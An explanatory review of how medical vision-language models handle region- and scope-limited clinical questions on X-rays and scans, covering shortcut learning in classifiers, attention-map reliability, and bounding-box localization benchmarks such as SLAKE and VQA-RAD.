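# Whether medical vision-language models follow region and scope limits in clinical instructions

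## What an instruction limited to a region asks of a model

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text and answers in text. In medicine, the image may be an X-ray, a slice of a CT or MRI scan, or a photograph of skin, and the text may be a clinician's question about one part of the image. For example, a clinician could upload a chest X-ray and write, "Look only at the left lower lobe. Is there consolidation?"

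The request sets two limits. "Only at the left lower lobe" is a region constraint, which ties the answer to a place in the image. The question about consolidation is a scope constraint, which limits the answer to one finding and excludes the heart, the ribs and the treatment. A model can break either limit and still produce a fluent, sometimes correct, sentence.

### Lobes, consolidation and the side of the film

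The lobes are the main divisions of the lungs. The right lung has three, and the left has an upper and a lower lobe separated by the oblique fissure, a slanting fold of the lung's lining. *Fleischner Society Glossary of Terms for Thoracic Imaging* (Bankier, 2024) defines these terms for radiologists. It also defines consolidation, in which fluid or other material has replaced the air in the alveoli, the tiny sacs where gas exchange takes place. Air lets X-rays through, so the filled part of the lung looks evenly whiter than normal lung. Pneumonia is a common cause, but the term describes only the appearance.

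A frontal X-ray flattens the chest, so the lobes overlap in the image. Because the fissure between them slants, the top of the left lower lobe lies behind the upper lobe. Students therefore learn to describe upper, middle and lower zones, each about a third of the lung's height, and Radiology Masterclass' *Chest X-ray Anatomy* warns that these zones do not match the lobes. To place a white area in the lower lobe, a radiologist checks which borders have disappeared. Disease in the left lower lobe blurs the outline of the diaphragm, while disease in the lingula, the part of the upper lobe beside the heart, blurs the heart's left edge. Even a reader who follows the request exactly therefore uses some evidence from outside the lobe, so the word "only" limits what the answer is about more strictly than it limits which pixels may inform it.

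The model also has to tell the patient's left from right. Radiologists view a frontal film as if facing the patient, so the patient's right is on the viewer's left, and the left lower lobe is at the lower right of the picture. CT slices follow the same convention. Because the body is nearly symmetrical, and a few people's organs are in mirror image (situs inversus), radiographers put a left or right marker on the film. *Determining the anatomical site in knee radiographs using deep learning* cites a case in which the marker was missing, doctors opened the wrong side of a premature baby's chest to treat a collapsed lung, and the baby died.

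Human readers confuse sides too. In *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies*, Weng, Chou and colleagues (2025) found a clear side error in 120 of 10,000 X-ray reports (1.2%) from a Taiwanese hospital group. They compared the reports with the doctors' orders without reopening the images, so they would have missed a report that was wrong but matched its order. They list the removal of a patient's only working kidney among the harms from such errors. Placing a finding in the wrong structure can also lead to the wrong treatment. A large collection of fluid around the lung makes the bottom of the film white, much as consolidation does. But the fluid lies outside the lobe and may need a drain, whereas pneumonia inside the lobe usually calls for drugs.

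### From the film to the answer

MedGemma, an open medical VLM from Google, is a convenient example because its design is public. It follows the architecture of Gemma 3, Google's general-purpose model (*MedGemma Technical Report*, 2025). Software first resizes the film to 896 by 896 pixels. Gemma 3 then divides this square into a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, 2026).

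A neural network called the vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers. The encoder exchanges information between patches, so the vector for a patch over the left lower lobe also contains some information about the rest of the film. An averaging step then merges each block of 4 by 4 patches, leaving a 16 by 16 grid of 256 vectors, called image tokens. A final projection gives them the same length as the vectors that the language model uses for words. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes both steps. Each image token covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels, so a lower lobe that filled an area of 280 by 280 pixels would account for 25 tokens, about a tenth of the image. The averaging is a design choice, and a related Google model described in *PaliGemma* (2024) has 4,096 image tokens for a picture of the same size.

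A tokenizer splits the question into words and fragments of words, each with its own vector. In PaliGemma, the image tokens come first in the sequence, then the question, then the answer. To generate the answer, the language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, often the most probable, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The first token of the answer may be "yes" or "no", in which case the model generates any explanation afterwards.

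The words "left lower lobe" can influence the answer only through attention, the operation by which each position in the sequence collects information from others. In a single attention step the position that is about to produce the answer receives a weighted sum,

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ,

where the v's are vectors computed from the tokens of image and text, and the weights a are positive and add up to 1. Training can teach the model to put large weights on the lobe when the question names it. But the architecture sets no minimum for the lobe's share and no maximum for everything else. The encoder, for its part, never receives the question: MedGemma's developers could compute the image tokens in advance during training, which works only because those tokens are the same whatever the clinician asks.

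The usual training objective does not force the answer to depend on the patches of the named region either. It penalizes the model by −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. If a cue elsewhere on the film predicts "yes" as well as the lobe does, the penalty is the same whichever one the model uses. The answer may still depend on the named region, but that has to be tested by experiment. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?*, compared attention with the relevant regions in eight medical models and found a weaker match on medical images than on everyday photographs. Attention weights are only a partial guide, though, because information has already moved between patches by the time the weights are measured.

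Cropping the film to the lobe would force the model's answer to depend on that region, but it would also remove the side marker, the heart and much of the diaphragm. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) attributes a loss of accuracy to missing context of this kind.

### Names, marks and limits on the answer

A clinician can name a region, mark it on the film or type its coordinates, and each method requires something different of the model. Given a name such as "left lower lobe", the model has to work out which part of this patient's film it refers to. That takes knowledge of anatomy and the left-right convention, and some allowance for unusual anatomy. If the clinician draws a box on the film, the model does not have to locate the region from a name. However, the box's lines change the pixels, and therefore the patches, beneath them, and the model has to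 treat the lines as an instruction rather than as part of the patient. If the clinician types the coordinates of the box's corners, the model has to match those numbers to positions in the image.

A scope constraint limits which findings the answer should cover, regardless of location. "Is there consolidation?" limits the answer to one finding even if the clinician is asking about the whole film. A model may respect the region but break the scope, for example by describing a nodule in the left lower lobe when asked only about consolidation there. It may also keep to the scope by answering just "yes", but base that answer on the wrong lung.

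### Five ways to fail

If a model is asked whether there is consolidation in the left lower lobe, and the film shows it only in the left upper lobe, the right answer is no. A model that responds to the wrong region answers yes because it has detected a real abnormality outside the region specified. Such errors are probably common on chest films, where the lingula and the lower lobe are close together.

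If the consolidation is in the right lower lobe instead, a model can confuse the sides. It takes "left" to mean the left half of the image, where the patient's right lung appears, and again answers yes. Here too the model looks in the wrong place, but the cause is a display convention, so even a model that locates every structure perfectly can make the mistake.

A model may also answer from what is usually true. If the answer to most training questions about consolidation was "yes", then "yes" is a good guess even without the image. For questions about position, the model can guess from an anatomical prior, which is what it has learned about where organs normally lie. Wolf, Hillenhagen and colleagues (2025), in *Your other Left!*, give the example of a model that places the liver to the right of the stomach because livers are normally there. This is correct for nearly everyone, but wrong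 for a patient with situs inversus or one whose organs have shifted after surgery or under pressure from a tumor. Such guesses rely on shortcuts, which are cues that predict the right answer in the test data but are not the evidence the question asks about. X-ray classifiers with no language component learn shortcuts too.

Sometimes the image does not show the requested region. The film may stop above the base of the lungs, the clinician may have uploaded a knee image by mistake, or a surgeon may have removed the lobe years ago. A sound answer points this out. Answering "No consolidation" is misleading because a clinician will read it as a normal result.

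Last, the answer may add to the request or leave part of it out. "Yes, and the heart is enlarged; start antibiotics" adds a finding and a treatment. "The left lung is abnormal" omits the lobe and the finding. Additions are harder to judge than omissions. A radiologist who noticed a collapsed right lung while checking the left lower lobe would mention it, and few clinicians would object, however narrow the question.

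A single answer seldom shows which of these has happened. If both lower lobes show consolidation, a model that reads the correct lobe, one that reads the lobe on the other side and one that always answers yes will all be right. Researchers therefore distinguish correctness from grounding, which is the dependence of an answer on the relevant image evidence. They test grounding by changing something, such as the side named in the question or the pixels inside the lobe, and checking whether the answer changes as it should. Many papers also use "grounding" for drawing a box around a structure. That skill is localization, and a model that outlines the lobe correctly when asked may still base its answer about consolidation on something else.

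### Question sets and scores

This research often uses two public question sets, VQA-RAD and SLAKE. *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images* (Lau, Gayen and colleagues, 2018) introduced VQA-RAD, which has 3,515 questions that clinical trainees wrote about 315 images of the head, chest and abdomen. *SLAKE* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2021) has 14,028 questions in English and Chinese about 642 images, on which physicians outlined organs and diseases.

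SLAKE provides a bounding box around each outlined structure, so it can test localization as well as answers. VQA-RAD has no boxes, but its manual scoring took account of how specific an answer was. Lau and colleagues gave "right lung" half a point when the question asked for the lobe and the correct answer was "right upper lobe". Both sets are small and well known. MedGemma's developers trained on parts of each, and for VQA-RAD they used a revised split because the original has some images in both training and test. A high score on either set is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well on films from another hospital.

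The standard score for a predicted box is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and correct boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 100 by 100 pixels and one is shifted 50 pixels to the side, they share 50 × 100 = 5,000 pixels. Together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 5,000 = 15,000 pixels, so the IoU is 5,000/15,000, or about 0.33. Many studies count a box as correct only if its IoU is at least 0.5, so they would count this one as incorrect.

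IoU also falls when a box is the wrong size. A box of 200 by 200 pixels that completely contains the correct box of 100 by 100 scores 0.25. A box on the wrong lung scores 0, the same as a box in an empty corner, so the score alone can't be used to identify a confusion of sides. Google's *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives a mean IoU of 38% for boxes around named chest anatomy, up from 3.1% for the previous version. That is slightly better than the half-shifted pair, although the average could come from a mixture of excellent boxes and complete misses.

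Yes-or-no answers need a different score, balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on films with the finding and the accuracy on films without it. If 80 of 100 films show consolidation in the left lower lobe, a model that always answers yes is right 80% of the time. Its balanced accuracy is the average of 100% and 0%, or 50%, the same as a coin toss. Among the free-form questions in VQA-RAD, "yes" is the correct answer 405 times and "no" 406 times, so always giving the same answer gains almost nothing over guessing, even under plain accuracy.

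Even if a question set has equal numbers of yes and no answers, a model can still guess from the wording. Suppose a set has 100 questions about consolidation, 80 of them with the answer yes, and 100 about rib fractures, 20 of them with the answer yes. A model that always answers yes to consolidation and no to fractures is right on 80 of the 100 positive cases and 80 of the 100 negative ones, so it reaches a balanced accuracy of 80% without using the images. SLAKE is designed to prevent this by balancing individual questions, pairing "Is this a study of the abdomen?" equally often with abdominal and other images. For sets without that precaution, researchers can run a text-only control, which gives the model the questions without the images, and compare the result with its normal score.

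## Correct diagnoses drawn from the wrong part of the image

Shortcuts in medical imaging predate VLMs. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers repeatedly found them in image classifiers, which take an image and return a probability for each disease on a fixed list. Classifiers can't take questions, so nobody could ask one to look only at the left lower lobe. But their training, like that of VLMs, did not specify which pixels to base the answer on.

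### The hospital as a clue to pneumonia

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a classifier on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai, then tested it on other patients from those two hospitals and on patients from Indiana. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.931 for the NIH and Mount Sinai patients and 0.815 for the Indiana patients.

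Much of the first figure came from recognizing the hospital. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the films had the pneumonia label, against 1.2% at NIH. Most of the Mount Sinai films came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and the software that extracted labels from Mount Sinai's reports counted even a possible pneumonia as positive. Ranking every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861. The classifier could exploit this difference because the hospital can be identified from the image. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai films. When Zech and colleagues scored the pneumonia classifier on each hospital separately, so that recognizing the hospital couldn't help, its AUC fell to 0.805 and 0.733.

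One clue to the hospital was the metal side marker, which has no bearing on whether a lung has pneumonia. Erasing the marker would not have solved the problem. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH films into 49 squares, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suspect the cause is differences in scanning, image processing and file compression, which affect the whole image, including the lungs.

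To test whether the unequal pneumonia rates were responsible, the researchers assembled training sets that differed only in those rates. With 5% pneumonia at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise, since only 39 films there showed pneumonia, but I would not attribute a gap that large to chance, because the probability of it arising that way was below one in a thousand.

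### COVID-19 and the edges of the film

Early in the pandemic, developers had few X-rays of patients with COVID-19, so they took positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another. Any difference between the two sources then predicted the diagnosis perfectly. Joseph Janizek, quoted by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), calls this "worst-case confounding".

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced the approach by training classifiers on 408 COVID-positive films, mostly from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. The classifiers lost half their predictive performance on films from new hospitals. Saliency maps, which color each pixel by its estimated influence on the output, highlighted the lungs in some films, but they also highlighted side markers, arrows and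 image edges.

The researchers then tested the markers directly by swapping them between one positive and one negative film. The swap cut the predicted odds of COVID-19 about 280-fold for the positive film and raised them about a million-fold for the negative one. Almost none of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had as large an effect.

DeGrave and colleagues took both the positive and negative films from the region of Valencia in Spain, but performance again dropped on outside data. The negatives still came from a single hospital and the positives from several, over different years. How people assemble a dataset does matter, however. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each look for one type of shortcut. It reports sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a collection compiled by computer scientists, but neither in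 three collections that medical professionals had curated.

Testing a classifier at a new hospital can fail to reveal that it relies on a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognize the direction of the X-ray beam at hospitals they have never trained on, so a classifier that relied on beam direction might still pass the test. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of these COVID-19 models was probably rare or nonexistent.

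### The drain beside the collapsed lung

A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. Many chest X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" therefore show a patient who has already been diagnosed and treated.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) had a radiologist review the errors of a classifier trained on the NIH films. Many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then sorted all the pneumothorax films in the test set and found a drain in 80% of them. The classifier's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The overall AUC of 0.87 hides this weaker performance on patients without a drain, who most need the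 diagnosis because an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

An untreated pneumothorax may also be smaller and harder to see, so the gap alone does not prove that the classifier used the drain. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides better evidence from two datasets, in which classifiers were more confident of a pneumothorax when the film showed a drain, even if there was no pneumothorax.

The chest-drain shortcut comes from medical practice rather than from a badly assembled dataset, so it may work equally well at other hospitals. A region constraint may not prevent it, because the drain usually lies on the same side of the chest as the collapsed lung, and a box around that lung would often contain it. A model could then stay within the region and still base its diagnosis on the drain.

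Average accuracy can hide such failures in VLMs too. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes models whose performance is good overall but drops sharply on particular findings.

### Attention inside and outside the box

Researchers can ask a VLM about one structure and see which image patches receive attention. Liu and colleagues, whose comparison of medical images with photographs is described above, built the VGMED dataset for this purpose. It contains 13,962 medical images, each with a box around an organ or lesion, and about 28,000 combinations of image, box and question. Half of the questions ask whether the structure is present, and the others ask about its appearance, such as whether a kidney is enlarged. GPT-4 helped write the questions, and clinicians discarded any that needed much medical knowledge or could be answered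 without the boxed region. The aim was to distinguish errors caused by missing medical knowledge from errors caused by attending to the wrong part of the image.

For each of eight medical models, the researchers took the attention from the last token of the input to every image patch. They then computed the attention ratio:

attention ratio = (attention inside the box ÷ total attention on the image) ÷ (patches inside the box ÷ all patches)

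A ratio of 1 means that the box receives the share it would get if the model spread its attention evenly. Suppose the box around a lower lobe covers 25 of 256 patches, or 9.8% of the image. If it receives 20% of the attention, the ratio is 20 ÷ 9.8, or about 2. If it receives 5%, the ratio is about 0.5.

The match was weaker on medical images than on photographs in all eight models, across most of their layers. A general-purpose model, LLaVA-1.5, showed the same drop, while the medical models attended to the right objects in photographs. The difficulty therefore seems to lie in medical images rather than in one weak group of models. Replacing one model's vision encoder with one trained on biomedical images did not remove the difficulty.

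The comparison is limited because a pancreas on a CT slice often lacks the clear outline of a dog on a lawn. Each question about presence also names a structure that is in the image, so the right answer is always yes, and a model can give it without using the image. The questions are a fair test of where the model's attention goes by default, but they don't reliably show whether its answer depended on that attention.

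The proposed remedy, VGRefine, changes the attention while the model runs and needs no further training. Each layer of a language model runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Liu and colleagues first used photographs to find the 20 heads whose attention best matched the boxes. For a new medical image, the software averages the maps from those heads, identifies the half of the patches with the least attention, and stops the question's tokens from collecting information from those patches at one middle layer.

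With this change, the average accuracy of HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, an open medical VLM, rose from 65.3% to 68.4% on four question sets. On a larger benchmark with eight types of image, it rose from 71.3% to 74.4%. Accuracy rose by almost 7 points on questions about pathology images, but by only 0.4 points on SLAKE.

Liu and colleagues argue from such gains that poor grounding was holding the models back. That is plausible, but one of their own checks makes it less convincing. Discarding 30% of the patches worked almost as well as discarding 90%, and all the settings in between gave averages within half a point of each other. If the benefit came from aiming attention precisely at the lesion, the amount removed should matter more. Higher accuracy also does not show that the model now keeps to a region the user has named.

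### Good recognition, poor pointing

*XBENCH* (Luo, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compared how well seven models recognize findings with how well they locate them, using 12,601 cases from seven chest X-ray datasets. The models follow the design of CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a phrase such as "pneumothorax". They are simpler than the VLMs a clinician would question and don't write answers. A heat map shows which parts of the image match the phrase best. In the pointing test, a model scores a hit if the hottest point of the map falls inside the region that radiologists marked.

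The best model, CARZero, recognized small findings well but often pointed to the wrong part of the image. On the VinDr-CXR dataset, its hit rate was 0.33 for pneumothorax, 0.26 for calcification and 0.38 for nodules and masses, compared with 0.76 for an enlarged heart. Its pneumothorax score ranged from about 6% to 43% across the other datasets, so the 0.33 can't be assumed to hold on other datasets.

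Size accounts for part of the contrast, because a large heart near the middle of the film is easy to hit by accident. BiomedCLIP, one of the weakest models, averaged a 9% hit rate across the findings in another dataset but hit the enlarged heart 42% of the time. Unlike the attention ratio, the pointing test doesn't correct for this.

Across the seven models, better recognition went with better pointing (R² = 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship). Luo and colleagues read this as a sign that progress in one usually brings progress in the other. That may be right for choosing between models, but a clinician checking a film for a suspected pneumothorax needs the figures for that finding more, and in the figures for individual findings, recognition and pointing diverge.

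### What a heat map can prove

There are good reasons to doubt that a map shows where the answer came from, although VGMED and XBench both treat it that way. Besides the mixing of information between patches mentioned earlier, the model multiplies each attention weight by the patch's value, and the map shows only the weight. If one patch has weight 0.9 and value 0.1, and another has weight 0.1 and value 5, they contribute 0.09 and 0.5 to the sum. The map would show the first patch as nine times hotter, although the second contributes over five times as much.

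Researchers had this argument about text before they had it about medical images. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found no consistent correlation between attention weights and two other measures of a word's importance, one of which was the change in the output after removing the word. They also shuffled the weights, or searched for very different ones, and often got nearly the same output, as *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) recounts. If two very different maps go with the same answer, neither can be treated as the explanation for it.

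Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, took a milder view after altering the attention weights in trained text classifiers. They concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a fail-safe indicator of it. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to the critics that such results do not rule out attention as an explanation, and proposed four tests of when it can serve as one. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), which summarizes the dispute, notes that one of those tests also found alternative weights, and that most of the debate concerned small text classifiers with a single attention mechanism. A VLM has dozens of layers, so neither side's results automatically apply to it.

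Liu and colleagues justify their use of attention on practical grounds. Earlier work had found it a reliable guide in photographs, and it produces the whole map in one run of the model, while the alternative of covering patches to see what changes takes a new run for every patch.

In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) covered each of the 256 patches of a chest film in turn, measured how much the model's preference for its answer changed, and compared the results with the attention map. For MedGemma, the rank correlation was −0.098 on a scale from −1 to 1, and on a second dataset it was +0.061. Both are close to zero, which I take to mean that attention carried almost no information about which patches mattered, rather than that it favored the less important ones. Another model, LLaVA-Rad, had a correlation of +0.137, but it gave the same answer without the image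 99.1% of the time, so the patches had little influence for its attention to match.

Two X-ray classifiers served as controls, and their maps matched the radiologists' outlines better than shuffled maps did. The contrast with the VLMs is not clear-cut, because a map that combined attention with gradients put MedGemma's hottest point inside the outline in up to 51% of cases, compared with 37.5% for one of the classifiers. Covering one patch at a time can also miss regions the model uses. If consolidation fills ten patches, hiding one leaves nine that show the same thing, and the answer may not change.

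Attention can still be informative. *PSF-Med* (2026) found that models attended 41% less to the correct region on questions where rewording flipped their answer, though it calls overlap with a box an imperfect proxy for grounding. The soundest use of a map is to suggest what to test in an experiment, as DeGrave and colleagues did. Experiments can also work without a map. CheXagent, a VLM for chest X-rays, doesn't expose its attention, so Sadanandan and Behzadan covered the region a radiologist had boxed and compared the effect with that of covering a random area of the same size. Covering the boxed region had a much larger effect on one dataset, but they could not detect a difference on another.

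## Locating a named organ: the SLAKE bounding-box test

A model has to find the liver before it can answer a question about the liver alone. Chen and colleagues tested this step by turning SLAKE's bounding boxes into 418 requests such as "Locate the liver", each with one image and one correct box.

The prompt specified a fixed format for the four coordinates and included the image's width and height to give the scale. A short program then took the first set of coordinates from the reply. The researchers tested five general-purpose models, two medical ones (MedGemma-4B and Lingshu-7B) and Grounding DINO, a detector trained on everyday photographs to draw a box around whatever a phrase describes. For comparison, they also scored a box fixed at the center of every image. Organs often lie near the middle of a scan, so this box reached a mean IoU of 0.10.

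| Model | Boxes with IoU of at least 0.5 | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 18.2% | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.9% | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.9% | 0.16 |
| GLM-4V-Plus | 4.3% | 0.13 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 3.6% | 0.11 |
| Fixed center box | 2.6% | 0.10 |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.6% | 0.07 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.7% | 0.08 |
| MedGemma-4B | 0.0% | 0.05 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3-Flash reached an IoU of 0.5 about seven times as often as the center box did, so Chen and colleagues understate their performance when they describe all the models as at or barely above the center box. Still, more than four in five of the two models' boxes fell short of that threshold. Formatting errors do not explain the poor results, since the general-purpose models returned a usable box for 99% to 100% of requests. Both medical models did worse than the center box despite their medical training.

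Models had the most trouble with small targets. When asked to locate a lesion or nodule, they often drew a box around the whole organ or a quarter of the image. A 200-by-200-pixel box around a 40-by-40-pixel lesion has an IoU of only 0.04. In one of the paper's examples, every model failed on a small lung cancer.

Chen and colleagues found that some models, but not all, also put the box on the wrong side of a chest X-ray, so one model's results can't be assumed to hold for another. A model that chose between the two lungs at random would be wrong about half the time, so an error rate well above that would suggest that the model takes "left" to mean the left side of the image.

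### Naming an organ is easier

A model that draws poor boxes may still recognize anatomy. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five general models 198 multiple-choice questions with images, and two radiologists judged the models' explanations. The models named the organ or body region correctly in 99.0% to 100% of cases. GPT-5.2 named it correctly every time, while in the SLAKE test the earlier GPT-5.1 and the later GPT-5.5 had mean IoUs of only 0.16 and 0.24.

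A model can recognize a chest image from its general appearance, but to draw a box it must find the edges of one structure. The models in this study also had the text of the question, and a question that mentions a cough suggests the image shows a chest.

The radiologists also checked whether each explanation identified the abnormality and described its location. Scores ranged from 68.2% to 88.4% for identification and from 84.8% to 95.5% for location. Every model scored higher on location, which is odd. Perhaps some questions revealed the location, or the radiologists accepted fairly loose descriptions. In either case, a phrase such as "in the right upper lobe" can be correct even if the model could not have outlined the abnormality. Questions about which of two organs lies further left test another skill, and they don't require a box either.

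### Showing the model only the right organ

If a model answers badly because it uses the wrong part of the image, cropping the image to the right part should help. Chen and colleagues tested this on the 589 SLAKE questions about organs, abnormalities, positions and sizes. Four models answered each question twice, once with the whole image and once with the image cropped to the correct bounding box.

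Accuracy on closed questions, which have a yes-or-no or single-word answer, fell for all four models. GPT-5.5 lost 18.0 points, from 84.8% to 66.8%. Gemini-3-Flash fell from 78.3% to 66.8%, and Gemini-2.5-Pro from 72.7% to 64.3%. GPT-5.1, which started lowest at 60.9%, lost only 0.9 points. The crop removed most of the better models' advantage. Scores on open questions fell by 3.7 to 8.6 points, but software scored those answers by matching words, and nobody had checked its scores against a human's.

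The boxes were correct, so poor localization can't explain the loss, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the missing context. For example, a loss is almost inevitable when a question asks where in the image an organ lies, because a picture filled by that organ no longer contains the answer.

But cropping also changes the image's scale and framing, and models may be worse at reading such images. The paper acknowledges that it did not test for this and proposes a control in which the box stays fixed while the crop includes more or less of the surroundings. If context matters, accuracy should rise as the crop includes more of the neighboring anatomy. However, a wider crop also makes the organ smaller within the frame, so the control would need a companion test that keeps the image at full size and blanks out everything outside the box.

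### Two versions of the paper, two conclusions

The first version of the paper reported that correct boxes helped. Gemini-2.5-Pro's accuracy on SLAKE's closed-ended questions rose from 39.0% with the whole image to 44.3% with the correct box. Two other models improved from 66.9% to 71.2% and from 49.7% to 54.2%. Chen and colleagues concluded that poor localization was probably the main limit on the models' performance, and that better boxes would fix it.

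The researchers later found that some requests had exceeded the providers' usage quotas and returned empty replies, which the evaluation had recorded as answers. When they repeated the runs, Gemini-2.5-Pro's accuracy with whole images was 70.0% instead of 39.0%. This 31-point correction is larger than any change that cropping to the correct box made in the new runs.

A second fault affected the runs in which models cropped the image to their own boxes. The program that read the coordinates accepted them only in square brackets, and in one run it discarded up to half of GPT-5.1's boxes. Without a box, the model received the whole image, but its answer still counted as a cropped one. With the program corrected, cropping lowered accuracy on SLAKE's closed questions by 8 to 12 points for three of the four models and raised it by about one point for GPT-5.1.

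The corrections do not cover the two other models that had improved in the first version. The later version lists them under the names Qwen-VL-Max and GLM-4V-Plus, with the same whole-image scores, but leaves both out of the new crop comparison, so it neither confirms nor withdraws their gains. The harm from cropping is well supported for the four models in the new runs, but less certain as a general rule.

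Empty replies and wrong answers look the same in an accuracy figure, so such a test should count empty and unreadable replies separately for each condition. The first version gave some of these counts. In one condition, the program could not read 98.9% of Gemini's replies, which should have ruled out any conclusion about how well Gemini used the region.

### Giving the coordinates and keeping the image

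Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, also used SLAKE's correct boxes, but left the image whole and put the coordinates in the question. They tested four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model answered both directly, in a word or phrase, and after reasoning step by step.

Without the box, step-by-step reasoning made all four models less accurate. The accuracy of Hulu-Med-7B, a medical model, fell from 87.4% to 63.2%. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model reasoning in steps first describes the image and then relies more on that description than on the image itself, so an early misreading carries through to the answer.

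The coordinates helped most in this setting, raising step-by-step accuracy by about 7 to 9 points. Their effect on direct answers ranged from a loss of 0.09 points for Hulu-Med-7B to a gain of 6.04 for Qwen3-VL-8B. When the researchers supplied wrong boxes along with wrong descriptions of the image, step-by-step accuracy fell sharply, so the models were evidently using at least one of the two hints.

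These results fit the lost-context explanation, because the models received the region's location along with the full scan. They don't prove it, since none of the four models was in the crop experiment. The coordinates can also reveal answers, because a box in the upper left corner shows where the organ is, and a box around an abnormality suggests that there is one. A model could therefore gain accuracy without looking at the region more closely. Still, for a clinician using an ordinary VLM, the two studies together support naming the region or marking it on the full image rather than cropping to it. Some models accept a marked region as a separate input.

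### Learning to answer and learning to locate

Chen and colleagues also tested whether training on medical questions teaches a model where things are in an image. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open general-purpose model that had a mean IoU of 0.11 on the 418 requests before this training. All three versions trained on the same 7,765 questions and answers from the training portions of SLAKE and VQA-RAD. The first version had no other training data. The second also trained on location requests, but with shuffled boxes that belonged to other examples. The third trained on location requests with the true boxes, which made up 15% of its training mix.

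The version trained only on answers improved from 64.6% to 77.1% on SLAKE's closed questions, but it stopped producing bounding boxes. None of its 418 replies contained usable coordinates. Measuring only accuracy would have missed this loss.

The version trained on shuffled boxes produced coordinates again, but its mean IoU was 0.02, well below that of the center box. It had relearned the format without learning where organs are. The version trained on the true boxes reached a mean IoU of 0.36 on images it had not seen in training. Over all 418 requests, its mean IoU was 0.39, and 40.2% of its boxes had an IoU of at least 0.5, more than twice the share for any untrained model.

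On closed questions, the three versions scored 77.1% with answers only, 79.7% with shuffled boxes and 78.4% with true boxes. Repeating the answers-only training from a different random starting point gave 80.1%, so differences of this size mean little. Learning correct organ locations did not noticeably improve the model's answers about organs, and learning wrong locations did not make them worse. This is hard to explain if the model finds the organ first and then answers from that region. More likely, the model learned the two skills largely separately. If so, a correct box is weak evidence that the answer came from inside it.

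The accuracy gains were also narrow. About three quarters of the training questions came from SLAKE, and the answers-only version's score on VQA-RAD's open questions fell from 38.1% to 29.0%.

### Models trained to draw boxes

With enough examples, models can learn to locate anatomy well. In *RadVLM*, Deperrois, Matsuo and colleagues (2025) trained a chest X-ray model on about a million image-and-instruction pairs, including 80,000 requests to locate one of 29 named regions, such as the right lung or the aortic arch. They scored it by mean average precision (mAP), which rewards correct boxes and penalizes false ones, and they counted a box as correct if its IoU reached 0.5.

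RadVLM scored 85.3% for named anatomy. CheXagent scored 6.2% and another chest X-ray model, MAIRA-2, scored 19.8%, but neither had trained on the anatomy examples, so the comparison mostly shows the value of training on them. For abnormalities, RadVLM's score fell to 35.7%. One likely reason is that the aortic arch is in nearly the same place on every frontal film, so its usual position is a good first guess, whereas a nodule can be anywhere in the lungs. RadVLM scored 82.8% when the request was a phrase from a radiology report. Such phrases often name the structure, as in a description of a widened thoracic aorta.

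Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *MedLoc-R1*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training favors the ones that earn a reward. For each image the model proposes eight boxes. A box earns 1 if its IoU passes a threshold and 0 if it does not, and training then uses its advantage over the other seven:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the eight) ÷ standard deviation of the eight rewards

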